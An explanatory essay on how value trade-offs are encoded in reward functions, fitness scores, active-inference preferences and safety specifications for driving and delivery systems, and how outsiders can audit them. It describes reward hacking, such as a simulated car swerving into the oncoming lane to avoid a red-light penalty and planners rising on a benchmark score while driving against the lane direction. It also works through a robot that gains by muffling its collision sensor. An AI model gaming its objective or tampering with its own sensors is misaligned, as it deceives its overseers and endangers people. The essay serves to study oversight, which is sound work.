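# Where value commitments sit in AI system specifications and whether they can be scrutinised

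## What a value commitment is and which parts of a specification can hold one

A value commitment is any design choice that settles what is good, for whom it is good, or how much of other goods to give up for it. Somebody has to settle all three to build an AI system that pursues an objective, because its engineers must express, in a form a machine can use, which outcomes are better than others. In reinforcement learning, they write a formula that awards points as the system acts, and the system learns by trial and error to collect more of them. In evolutionary methods, they score whole candidate systems and keep the best. Other designs give the system an explicit model of its surroundings and of the outcomes it should bring about.

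Suppose a driverless car is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, and a gap opens that is probably long enough. Going now saves the passengers twenty seconds but carries a small chance of a crash. Facts about brakes and tyres don't settle how small that chance has to be, so somebody has to decide, and the decision ends up as numbers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark study of simulated driving, gives two reward formulas, the fuller of which has a coefficient of 3.0 on collisions and 0.000025 on each time step that passes. If we assume ten steps a second, waiting twenty seconds reduces the reward by 0.005, so on these two terms alone the car should take the gap whenever the chance of a crash is below 1 in 600. The full formula has other terms that would change this figure, so it isn't an estimate of how that system drives. But any pair of weights implies a trade-off of this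 kind, whether or not the designers worked it out.

### The parts of a learning system

An agent is whatever acts, here the driving software. The state is the situation it faces (positions, speeds, the colour of the light), and an action is what it does at one moment, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The reward function gives each step a number, the reward, and the return is the total reward over a whole drive. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the return as G(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where τ is the drive and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. Training searches for a policy with a high average return. Most training procedures also multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number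 between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. A stopping condition, such as arrival or a crash, ends the drive and all further reward.

A fitness function scores a whole candidate system, often by its average result over several runs, and the score determines which candidates survive. A project can use both reward and fitness functions. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), for example, software writes candidate reward functions for a driving agent, and a separate fitness function ranks the results by the rate of successful drives. A world model represents how the surroundings change and what each action leads to. Some world models also contain the preferences that a reward would otherwise supply.

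The specification is everything the designers write down or choose in order to define what the system should do: objective, environment, data, rules and stopping conditions. Training on the same specification can produce quite different systems. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two kinds of neural network to drive around a simulated version of Tartu, Estonia, with copies of the same policy driving every moving car. Both networks had the same rewards and the same map. On one public benchmark, the first left the road more than four times as often as the second, while the second ran red lights nearly twice as often as the first. No one could have predicted this gap from the reward formula. Experience may explain part of it, because the networks trained for similar lengths of time on the same hardware, which gave one 630 years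 of simulated driving and the other 57.

### Where a commitment can sit

Designers can settle a question of value in nine parts of a specification: the attributes they score, the ones they leave out, the weights, the discount factor and time horizon, the stopping conditions, what the sensors record, the training environment, the people who label data, and the written rules.

For driving, Knox and colleagues list attributes such as progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, passenger experience and effects on people outside the car. Someone must also choose how to measure each one. If progress means the share of the route covered, a service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer the second for their own commutes. Even "running a red light"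 has more than one definition. The Tartu simulator applies a penalty when the car's outline overlaps a red stop line. CARLA, the public simulator in which Sisask and colleagues tested their cars, also counts a violation if the light turns red when the car is past the line but not yet fully in the junction. Sisask and colleagues estimate that about 84% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected counted only under CARLA's broader definition.

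Leaving an attribute out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues, following earlier work, say that omission "implicitly expresses indifference". In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied the score of NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, which developers now also use as a training reward. The score gave no weight to driving in the right direction. They built 42 pairs of paths with nearly identical results on everything the score does count, but one path in each pair ran against the direction of the lane for 8.80 metres on average. The mean difference in score was 0.000019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two versions of a planner called ReCogDrive scored higher after reinforcement learning but kept to the correct direction less well. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both score and direction, so a zero weight allows bad conduct but does not by itself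 cause it. A later version of the score includes direction.

An attribute can also be on the list but have almost no effect on the result. The same score weights progress, time-to-collision and comfort at 5, 5 and 2. But comfort is pass or fail, and Zhu and colleagues found that it failed in only 0.14% of evaluations. A smooth ride and a rough one get the same comfort score if both pass.

The weights are the most visible commitments, though findings differ somewhat on how much they matter. *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports that changing the weights in its driving reward had only a minor effect on benchmark performance, whereas removing whole terms hurt it noticeably. But a benchmark score has weights of its own and need not reflect who bears the risk. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scored four possible overtaking paths by how well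 each fitted the reasons of three parties, including a policymaker and a driver, and the ranking of the paths varied significantly with the weight on each party. Some systems leave the choice of weights until after training. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) draw the weights at random for each simulated driver and supply them to the policy as an input, so one network can drive cautiously or aggressively, and whoever sets those inputs for use on the road makes the value commitment.

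The discount factor and the length of a time step also affect how much delay matters, though less obviously. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of its value and one forty seconds away for less than 2%. The simpler formula in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* sets the time penalty to zero, but any discount factor below 1 still makes a late arrival worth less than an early one. If the step is halved and the penalty per step stays the same, each second of delay is penalised twice as heavily. Knox and colleagues observe that nearly all the driving papers they reviewed discount future reward because it helps the learning algorithm, although the usual view is that tasks with a natural end call for no discounting. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats discounting as a normative question about which preferences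 over time a rational agent could have. Its seven axioms allow a discount factor that varies with the state and action and can temporarily exceed 1, provided the agent discounts in the long run.

A stopping condition can hold a value commitment, even though it looks like bookkeeping. In the Tartu training runs, each simulated driver draws its own penalty for hitting another vehicle, between 0 and 1, and a crash ends the drive only if that penalty is 0.5 or more. A driver whose trip ends also loses any reward it would still have earned, so the gap between drivers above and below 0.5 is larger than the difference in their penalties. If the rest of the trip would have lost points, ending it early is a gain, and a stopping rule can then make a crash attractive. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets separate end-of-drive amounts for success, for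 a crash and for leaving the road, and the amount for a crash is the same whatever the car hits.

The data from sensors and maps limits which distinctions the objective can make. Sisask and colleagues give their network the size and speed of nearby objects but not their type, because the perception software on their real car does not separate pedestrians from vehicles. The network may or may not be able to infer type from size and speed. Their map also uses the same symbol for stop lines and yield lines. Since yield signs are much more common in Tartu, they treat every such line as a yield line and attach no penalty to crossing it, even where the car should stop.

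The training environment also involves choices. In simulated Tartu, pedestrians follow fixed paths and the traffic lights are off in half of the episodes. Zhu and colleagues show that such details can greatly affect results. They ran the same planners in one simulator under two arrangements. In the first, a controller steered the simulated car along the requested path, and in the second, the simulator placed the car directly on the path. Reinforcement learning raised the score of one planner, Qwen-Drive, by 0.136 under the first arrangement and lowered it by 0.388 under the second.

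Some designers take their standard from people's judgements or behaviour. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) fits a reward's weights to the preferences people state when comparing example behaviours. Qwen-Drive's reward includes a term for how closely the system follows the path a human driver took, which brings that driver's habits into the objective. For language models, the standard comes from the people who judge answers. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that training a chatbot towards answers that users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions. They also call human disagreement about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem". If they are right, choosing whose judgements to collect partly decides whose interests count.

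Written rules state commitments in sentences. Examples include a traffic code, a list of clinical exclusions, and the specifications or constitutions that some developers publish for their language models. It is difficult to build such rules into training. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that hard clinical exclusions should not be encoded only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can accept a violation in return for enough benefit elsewhere. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) addresses the same problem by tracking expected reward and expected rule violations separately. The agent first narrows its options to the actions with the lowest expected violations.

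### Stated, implied and learned commitments

Some of these choices are much easier to see than others. This reference sorts them into three non-standard categories of its own: stated, implied and learned.

A stated commitment is written down explicitly, so anyone with the document can read it. For example, Sisask and colleagues state in their paper that they tested their car with every penalty set to the top of its range, so that crossing a red line counted for −1 and reaching a waypoint on the route for +0.25.

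An implied commitment is one that nobody wrote down but that follows from what the designers wrote or left out. In the Tartu simulator, a red stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction, so a car can pass the red light without a penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane. A careful reader could have found this from the map and the formula before training, but it came to light when the trained car did it. The manoeuvre made up the remaining 16% of the inspected red-light violations. When a system scores well on the objective as written but defeats its purpose, researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking. Knox and colleagues speak of loopholes instead, because both terms seem to them to blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed formula.

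A learned commitment exists only in the trained system. The Tartu reward has no term for stopping at stop signs, yet the car stops at them when another vehicle is approaching the junction. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, the junction was empty or the car had no need to interact with anyone. In 24%, it gave way before or after the sign rather than at it. In the other 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

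With unlimited computing power, one could perhaps derive giving way from the collision penalty, which would make it implied rather than learned. But the border between implied and learned depends on how much somebody can calculate in practice, and nobody could have worked out from the formula how close the other vehicle has to be, or that the habit would fail in those 14% of cases.

### What scrutiny requires

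In this report, a value commitment is open to scrutiny if someone outside the design team can find, understand, test and contest it.

Finding the specification is often the first obstacle to scrutinising it. Of ten autonomous-driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. Knox and colleagues obtained the missing details by writing to the researchers. Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier system called Gigaflow but could not be sure whether it penalised crossing a stop line, because the article describing it is inconsistent on this point.

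Understanding a weight of 5 on progress requires working out how much of other goods the system would give up for it. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises merging several objectives into one figure because this obscures those trade-offs. For healthcare, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* asks for a trail from a stakeholder's statement to a reward term or constraint, and then to the resulting behaviour. Testing a value choice means changing it, or the behaviour it governs, and observing the result, as Zhu and colleagues did with their matched paths. The same healthcare paper holds that if small changes to a reward produce qualitatively different policies, the study has found a problem in the specification and has not identified the best policy. Outsiders need access to do such work. Casper and colleagues report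 a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows more third-party scrutiny, with some loss of security and efficiency.

Contesting a choice means challenging it before somebody who can change it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) asks that people know how to object, that an impartial reviewer reconsider the decision promptly, with access to system-level material where it matters, and that an explanation and remedy follow. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) calls reward design "a political decision" and proposes a running document in which designers record how they built the reward, which stakeholders it affects and what recourse those people have. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) cites an argument that people can challenge a system's outputs without fully understanding them. That seems right for a single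 decision, such as a refused benefit, but somebody has to find a weight or an omission before anyone can object to it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) found that actual disputes often start from a concrete harm and widen to the design choices behind it.

An outsider can audit the specification, to see what its written objective and rules reward, permit and ignore, or audit the trained system, by examining its behaviour or the network's internals. Casper and colleagues draw a similar distinction, borrowed from safety engineering, between validation, which checks whether a specification meets people's needs, and verification, which checks whether the finished system meets the specification. A specification audit could have found the unguarded oncoming lane in Tartu, but it could not have shown whether a trained car would use it. Gigaflow's treatment of red lights was very similar,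 as far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, yet Gigaflow ran almost no red lights. Conversely, if a trained car crashes often, its driving alone does not show whether the formula penalised crashes too lightly or the training failed to find the good policy that the formula favoured. Knox and colleagues had this problem with several of the papers they reviewed, which reported how the cars drove but not what return they had earned.

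## One choice written as a reward, as a fitness score and as an explicit world model

How much a reader can find in a specification depends partly on the form its designers gave the objective. Suppose a delivery robot can reach its customers by two routes. The short one takes 6 minutes and carries a 1% chance of hitting someone. The safe one takes 10 minutes and, for simplicity, carries no such risk. Over a hundred deliveries, the short route saves 400 minutes and hits one person on average. So the robot should take the short route if its objective treats a collision as less bad than 400 minutes of delay, and the safe route if it treats a collision as worse.

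### A reward

Suppose the designers subtract 1 point for every minute and 300 points for every collision. The short route then has an expected return of −6 − (0.01 × 300) = −9 and the safe route has −10, so a robot that maximises its return takes the short route. It would take the safe route if the collision penalty were above 400 points. Anyone who has the formula can see that the designers treated hitting a person as equivalent to 300 minutes of travel, easily calculate how that affects the robot's choice, and argue for a different number.

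Because the reward arrives step by step, the learning algorithm can connect the loss of 300 points with what the robot did just before. But it can only learn from collisions that happen in training. A hundred practice runs along the short route have a 37% chance of including no collisions, and a robot that learned only from those runs would take the short route however large the designers made the penalty.

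### A fitness score

Suppose a second team uses an evolutionary method. They run each candidate controller for a 480-minute trial, count its deliveries, and copy the best ones with small changes. A collision puts the robot in the workshop for 60 minutes, so an average delivery on the short route takes 6 + (0.01 × 60) = 6.6 minutes. A candidate that always takes the short route makes about 73 deliveries, against 48 for one that always takes the safe route. The team therefore copies the short-route candidate, which hits about 0.7 people per trial.

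Nobody on this team specified a penalty for hitting somebody, but the score contains one of an hour, because that is how long the workshop takes to repair the robot. If a better workshop cuts the repair to 20 minutes, the penalty also falls to 20 minutes, although nobody has changed the objective. The score does not include injuries, so a collision that hurts someone but leaves the robot undamaged carries no penalty.

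The length of the trial also matters. Even if each collision wrecked the robot for the rest of the trial, the short-route candidate would still average about 55 deliveries, against 48 for the safe route, because it often gets through all 480 minutes without hitting anyone. So no repair time, however long, would make the safe route win a trial of this length. The trial would have to last about eleven hours before losing the robot after a collision changed the order. With the original one-hour repair, a team that wanted the safe route to win could penalise collisions in the score, but it would have to subtract more than 34 deliveries for each one.

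The total number of deliveries gives no sign of which decisions produced it. An overseer who sees only the figures 73 and 48 has no reason to suspect that the better candidate runs into people. (A later section collects recorded failures of this kind.)

Some systems have no score. In artificial life, researchers fill a simulated world with programs or creatures that copy themselves if they gather enough energy and die if they run out, so fitness is implicit in survival. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) distinguishes this kind of selection from optimising an objective. In the open-ended evolutionary algorithms it discusses, a candidate only has to meet a "minimal criterion", such as surviving long enough to reproduce, and many different candidates can meet it at once. Some of these algorithms also restrict competition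 to candidates in the same niche, so that unusual ones have time to develop.

If every robot that makes 40 deliveries in a trial may reproduce, both routes pass, and cautious and reckless robots can coexist for generations. If the threshold is 50, the cautious ones die out. Whoever sets the threshold is making a decision about pedestrian safety, though they may well think of it as one about productivity. Hamidi and Deacon observe that the objectives of artificial reinforcement learners ultimately come from engineers' design decisions. The same seems true of artificial life, though the decisions there look less like objectives: how much energy a delivery earns, how much a repair uses, and how crowded the streets are. In some of the algorithms Hamidi and Deacon describe, the environment has its own genome and evolves alongside the candidates, so anyone who checked the conditions of survival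 at the start of a run would have to check them again later.

### Preferences inside a world model

The third form comes from active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain perception and action in brains. An active inference agent has a generative model, a set of probabilities for how hidden states of the world (such as a child behind a parked van) change, how the agent's actions affect them, and what it will observe as a result. The designers assign a probability to each outcome the agent should bring about, rather than a separate reward, and the agent looks for plans whose predicted outcomes fit these prior preferences. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) compares this with reinforcement learning and describes reward as one more observation that an agent may or may not prefer.

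The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, and lower is better. Sajid and colleagues give several ways to write it, one of which is

G(π) = −E[ln Q(s | o, π) − ln Q(s | π)] − E[ln P(o | C)]

where π is the plan, s the hidden states, o the observations, Q the agent's beliefs and C the preferences. The first term is information gain: how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about the hidden states. The second is preference satisfaction, the average logarithm of the preference for whatever the agent expects to observe. Both carry a minus sign, so a plan does well if it is informative or if it leads to preferred outcomes.

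Suppose the robot's designers set a preference of 0.7 for arriving on time, 0.2999 for arriving late and 0.0001 for a collision. The short route has a 1% chance of hitting someone and otherwise gets the robot there on time. The safe route always gets it there late. On preference satisfaction alone, the short route has an expected log preference of 0.99 × ln 0.7 + 0.01 × ln 0.0001, or about −0.45. The safe route's is ln 0.2999, or about −1.20, so the robot again takes the short route. To reverse the choice, the designers would have to lower the collision preference to about 10⁻³⁷.

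Arriving 4 minutes late instead of on time lowers the log preference by 0.85, and a collision lowers it by 8.85. If each minute of delay counts equally, a collision is as bad as about 42 minutes of delay, which is less than in either of the other two forms. To match the 300 minutes in the reward function, the designers would have had to give a collision a preference of about 2 × 10⁻²⁸.

Including information gain makes the robot favour the risky short route slightly more. If it can observe exactly how each trip ended, the short route has an expected free energy of 0.39 and the safe route 1.20. The short route may or may not end in a collision, so observing the outcome provides information, while the safe route always ends the same way and provides none. With this term included, the collision preference would have to fall to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ before the robot took the safe route.

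Because the formula adds the two terms in the same units, it also sets how much knowledge offsets an injury. For this robot, about 13 bits of information offset one collision. This trade-off follows from the preferences the designer wrote, though no designer would state it explicitly.

Sajid and colleagues simulated agents crossing a small frozen lake, where the task was to reach a goal and avoid a hole, and each success scored 100. With the goal in a fixed place, agents with a preference of +4 for the goal and −4 for the hole (in log units) averaged 99.88. Agents with no preferences, guided only by curiosity, averaged 50.03. They went into the hole as often as they reached the goal, because finding either one reveals where the other is, which makes them equally informative. Choosing to give an agent no preferences is therefore also a value commitment.

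Sajid and colleagues turn expected free energies into probabilities of choosing each plan, using a temperature that controls how strongly the agent favours the plan with the better score. At a temperature of 1, the delivery robot would choose the short route about 69% of the time and the safe one otherwise. An overseer who knew all three preferences would also need to know the temperature to work out how often the robot would put pedestrians at risk.

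### Reading a labelled model

Supporters of active inference claim that this form is much easier to audit than a trained network. *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023) argues that because designers explicitly label the factors in a generative model, anyone can read the factors' contributions "directly off its structure". It even says that, at one level, committing to such a model "dissolves the explainability problem". The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment, and all of its authors are affiliated with VERSES, a company that develops the technology. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) restates the claim in more detail, saying that an observer can inspect the agent's beliefs, preferences, predictions and policies one by one and reconstruct why it acted as it did. Each variable has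 a defined role in the calculation, and the beliefs and preferences also mean something to a person.

Suppose the true risk on the short route is 3% and the robot still takes it. If the robot is a network trained on the reward function, an overseer can't tell from the route alone whether it underestimates the risk or the penalty for a collision is too low. In an explicit model, the overseer can look up the robot's risk estimate. If that is 1%, the robot has a false belief, and correcting it is a different task from changing what the robot values. Wilson and colleagues make a similar point when they trace unexpected behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in the model, which are fewer possible causes than there would be for a neural network.

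But the claim depends on the labels, which the designers chose. "Collision" in the robot's model might cover both a bump against a kerb and a broken leg, in which case the two carry the same penalty. Or the model may have no variable for the people who have to step off the pavement as the robot goes by. Readers of the model can see only the distinctions the designers made, so they have to work out independently which ones are missing.

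Wilson and colleagues encounter a version of this problem in their own example, a T-shaped maze with cheese at the end of one arm and an electric shock at the end of the other. An agent can first visit a cue that reveals which is which. They measure its agency by "empowerment", roughly the number of different outcomes it can reliably bring about, in bits. With beliefs set by hand, the agent has 1 bit at the start, about 1.58 after visiting the cue and 0 once it has entered an arm, which it can't leave. In a standard software version of the maze, however, each observation consists of a position, a reward and a context. Described that way, the agent already has maximum empowerment at the start, although only the description of what it observes has changed. Since Wilson and colleagues recommend different kinds of oversight for intermediate and high agency, the designer's choice of labels could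 affect which kind an agent gets.

Learned models often have no labels. If engineers train a network to predict what will happen next on the street, its internal variables are columns of numbers, and someone has to discover what, if anything, each one represents. (Networks sometimes develop world models that nobody asked for, and a later section describes attempts to interpret those.) Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024), who defend active inference in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, expect it to favour compact models that are easier to interpret because separate variables track separate causes. Albarracin and colleagues hope that shared modelling standards will help to scale up hand-labelled models. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they are predictions about what people will build. Albarracin and colleagues also suggest that a large language model could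 translate the agent's beliefs into plain English. They acknowledge that this would add a black box to the system, and an overseer who relied on the translation would have to audit the language model too.

In practice, preferences can become less explicit as the system grows. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, note that researchers who apply active inference to complicated environments commonly treat high values of the environment's own reward as the preferred observation. An overseer who inspects the preferences of such a system finds a reference to a reward function, and still has to scrutinise that function. Agents can also learn their preferences from the outcomes they achieve, so a delivery robot that was usually late could come to prefer being late. Sajid and colleagues count this kind of learning as an advantage, though they mention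 that the niche an agent settles into might look "reward minimising" from the standpoint of reinforcement learning.

Even when the labels are good, few people can judge the numbers beside them. A robot with a preference of 0.0001 for collisions chooses a route on which it hits someone once in every 100 trips, although the number looks like a strict safety limit of about one collision in 10,000. The preference enters the calculation through its logarithm, not as a limit on how often collisions may happen, so lowering it from 0.0001 to 0.00000001 only doubles the figure in the formula. A manager, a regulator or a resident of the street would probably approve 0.0001 and be astonished by how often the robot hit someone.

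Designers do not have to write the preferences as probabilities. Sajid and colleagues define them as a softmax of utilities, so designers can write ordinary utilities and let the software convert them. That would make the trade-off easy to read again, but the designers would be writing a reward function under another name. Torresan and colleagues say that specifying preferences "effectively corresponds" to designing a reward function and that researchers have given hardly any attention to how it should be done. Sajid and colleagues partly agree, but they maintain that matching a distribution of outcomes is a different aim from maximising reward. Designers could also try to fit the preferences to the choices of human couriers, but a proof covered in the next section shows that behaviour alone cannot separate what people believe from what they value.

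A reader may also understand every preference and still be wrong about what the agent will do. Torresan and colleagues trained agents to cross a 3 × 3 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. All the agents had the same final goal, but the researchers wrote it in four ways. "Hard" preferences put nearly all the probability on a single square, while "soft" ones spread it over nearby squares. Some agents had a separate preference for each time step, which gave them intermediate goals, and others had one fixed preference. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes. With hard preferences and intermediate goals, all ten reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Without intermediate goals, success fell sharply around episode 50 before recovering, and the agents sometimes rated plans that failed above plans that worked.

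The cause is that a hard preference can give a plan the agent knows nothing about a lower total risk than the best plan. Torresan and colleagues divide expected free energy into risk, ambiguity and novelty, where risk measures the distance between where the agent expects to be and where it prefers to be. Suppose a hard preference gives the goal square 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. An agent that knows it will be on a wrong square has a risk of about 4.6 for that step. An agent with no idea where it will be has a risk of about 1.9, because its spread-out beliefs overlap a little with the goal. The best plan takes four moves, the first three of which land on squares the agent knows to be wrong, so its risk totals about 13.9. A plan the agent has hardly ever tried, and knows nothing about, totals about 7.6 over the same four steps.

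Other parts of the calculation counteract this. The agents still reached the corner in most episodes, largely because they chose each action by adding up the support for it across all plans rather than following the single most probable plan. But someone reading the preferences would have seen "go to the bottom right corner" and no sign of a bias towards unfamiliar failures. The grid was also tiny. The agents had four actions and planned four moves, so they compared only 256 plans. Planning twenty moves would mean comparing about a trillion, and an overseer would have to simulate the agent to find out what it does, as with any other system.

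Preferences over observations also create a loophole. The delivery robot detects collisions with a bump sensor, and "collision" in its preferences means that the sensor fired. If the robot could muffle the sensor, the short route would always appear to end on time, and its expected free energy would be 0.36 instead of 0.39, so the robot would do better by muffling it. A stricter collision preference of 10⁻⁴⁰ makes the robot take the safe route while the sensor works, but it also greatly increases what the robot gains by muffling the sensor and taking the short route. The ambiguity term penalises unreliable observations, but it doesn't prevent this because a muffled sensor is consistent in never firing. Muffling also loses the robot some information gain, but too little to outweigh the benefit.

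Defenders can answer that the preferences should apply to states of the world, not to observations. Torresan and colleagues describe both options and use states in their experiment. If the robot's model includes the fact that muffling the sensor doesn't protect anybody, a preference against the state "person hit" gives the robot no reason to do it. This is an improvement over a reward that depends on the sensor reading, which has the same loophole and no equally clear way to close it. But the repair works only as long as the model contains the right state and tracks it correctly, so even more depends on the labels being correct.

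On balance, explicit models make it easier to separate a robot's mistakes from its priorities, at least where people write the states by hand. They don't make the priorities easier to judge, and in the delivery example the penalty for a collision was easier to see in the reward function. There is also no good evidence yet on how human auditors perform with explicit models. A useful test would give one group of auditors an explicit model and another a conventional reward function for the same task, and see which group better predicted what the system did. Neither Albarracin and colleagues nor Wilson and colleagues ran one. Friston and colleagues say that such models are "explicitly queryable" and open to forensic examination, but accept that they do not remove the dangers of bias, and that the underlying concerns about power and discrimination "cannot be resolved through narrowly technical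 means".

### A world model and a specification kept apart

In active inference, the preferences are part of the generative model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes another explicit design that deliberately keeps the two separate. An AI system would come with a mathematical world model, a safety specification that sets out which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier would prove that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification, and would produce a certificate that others can check.

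For the delivery robot, the world model would describe how pedestrians move and how quickly the robot can brake. The specification might require the chance of hitting a person to stay below 1 in 100,000 per trip. The short route fails because its chance is 1 in 100, and no saving of time can compensate, because the specification does not weigh time against risk. The main value commitment is now the limit, a number most people can understand. Residents could argue about it without understanding the world model, which someone who knows about traffic could check whether or not they agree with the limit.

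Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest a related design, "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could serve as a guardrail for a separate agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if that chance was too high. As in the first design, somebody outside the system has to define harm and choose the threshold.

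Both papers set out research programmes, and neither reports a working system that could supervise a general-purpose agent. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency allocated £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme to develop tools for the first approach, and Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the second. Formal proof has a good record in narrower settings, where engineers have proved important properties of the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler. But a kernel runs on hardware that comes with a precise description, and there is no comparable description of pedestrians.

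The main objection to this approach is that a proof about the robot is only as good as the world model behind it. If the model assumes that people never step out backwards from behind a van, the certificate is still valid when the robot hits someone who does. One reply is to make the proof cover a range of models, including pessimistic ones. This makes the guarantee more robust, but under a sufficiently pessimistic model no route passes, including the one called safe here. The robot then stays in the depot, and its owners have good reason to ask for a looser limit or a more optimistic model.

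The specification also has gaps. A robot that provably never hits anyone may still block wheelchair ramps if nobody thought to mention them. In the safety engineering terms that Casper and colleagues use, the proof provides verification but leaves validation to people. Harm in general is also much harder to specify than contact between a robot and a pedestrian. If the designers use a trained network to recognise harm, or to build the world model, they bring back the unlabelled variables that the explicit design was meant to avoid.

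Scientist AI relies more on learning, so it has more of this last problem. Its probabilities would come from a trained system, and an overseer would need a way to tell whether they were accurate for actions nobody had tried. A very capable predictor also might not remain free of goals, and its users might not leave it that way, since anyone could ask it which action is most likely to produce a result they want and then take that action.

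Even so, the separation would be useful without a full proof. The team that bred its robots for deliveries could run the winning robot through a simulation, count the collisions and compare the result with a written limit. An average of 0.7 people hit per trial would be enough to show that the robot fails.

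## What mathematics says can be inferred about an objective from behaviour

An overseer who has no specification to read can still try to infer a system's objective from its behaviour. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a policy and an environment and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formalised the problem in 2000, recognised that many reward functions fit the same policy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits every policy, because no policy can earn more than another. Researchers call an objective partially identifiable when several candidates would still fit after unlimited observation.

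Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which objectives are consistent with an agent's behaviour. They assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state, with no sampling error, and that the environment has finitely many states and actions. An overseer with a few weeks of logs has less information. Skalse and Abate also assume that the agent's preferences can be expressed as a reward function, although some natural preferences, including certain attitudes to risk, cannot.

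### Potential shaping

Suppose an agent moves along a chain from a starting state s0 to s1 and then to a goal. The step to s1 earns 0 and the step to the goal earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from s0 is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Now give each state a number Φ, its potential, and change the reward for every step from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 5 at s1 and 0 elsewhere. The step to s1 now earns 0 + (0.9 × 5) − 0 = 4.5, and the step to the goal earns 1 + 0 − 5 = −4. The return from s0 is still 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, although anyone who read only the two rewards would think that the designers valued s1 and wanted to keep the agent away from the goal.

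The agent can't exploit the new numbers either. If it waits at s1, it loses half a point at each step, because 0 + 4.5 − 5 = −0.5. Waiting forever gives a discounted total of −5, which is 1 point worse than moving on to the goal, the same gap as under the original reward. If the agent shuttles between s0 and s1, it gains 4.5 on the way out and loses 5 on the way back, and these cancel after discounting. The potentials of later states along a path cancel, so every return from a given state changes by the same amount, −Φ of that state. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in any environment. Designers use it to give a learning system earlier feedback. Some published driving rewards, described in the next section, contain bonuses that don't have this form and can change what the car should do.

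So a person can badly misjudge a reward function by reading it term by term, and can't tell from watching the agent which of the two formulas it learned from.

### What each kind of agent gives away

To infer what an agent values from what it does, an observer must assume some link between the two. Skalse and Abate call this link a behavioural model, and they analyse the three models that underlie most existing algorithms.

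The simplest model assumes that the agent always takes an optimal action. Its behaviour then shows which action is best in each state but not by how much. The delivery robot in the last section takes the short route whether the penalty for a collision is 0 or 399 points. In general, Skalse and Abate prove that an observer cannot distinguish two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, if there is some way of assigning a value ψ(s) to each state such that

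E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for exactly the actions that are optimal under R₁. That leaves a great deal of freedom. Except in a trivial environment with one state and two actions, some reward functions agree on the best policy and disagree about how to rank the others.

A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but it makes worse ones less often. It chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably it picks the better option. With β = 1 and the original penalty of 300 points, the short route has an expected return of −9 and the long route −10, and the robot takes the short one 73% of the time. With no penalty, the returns would be −6 and −10, and it would take the short one 98% of the time. An observer who knows β can therefore work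 out the penalty from how often the robot mistakenly takes the long route.

The third model, maximum causal entropy, assumes the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Skalse and Abate justify it with the example of a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster journey with several connections, because less can go wrong on the direct train.

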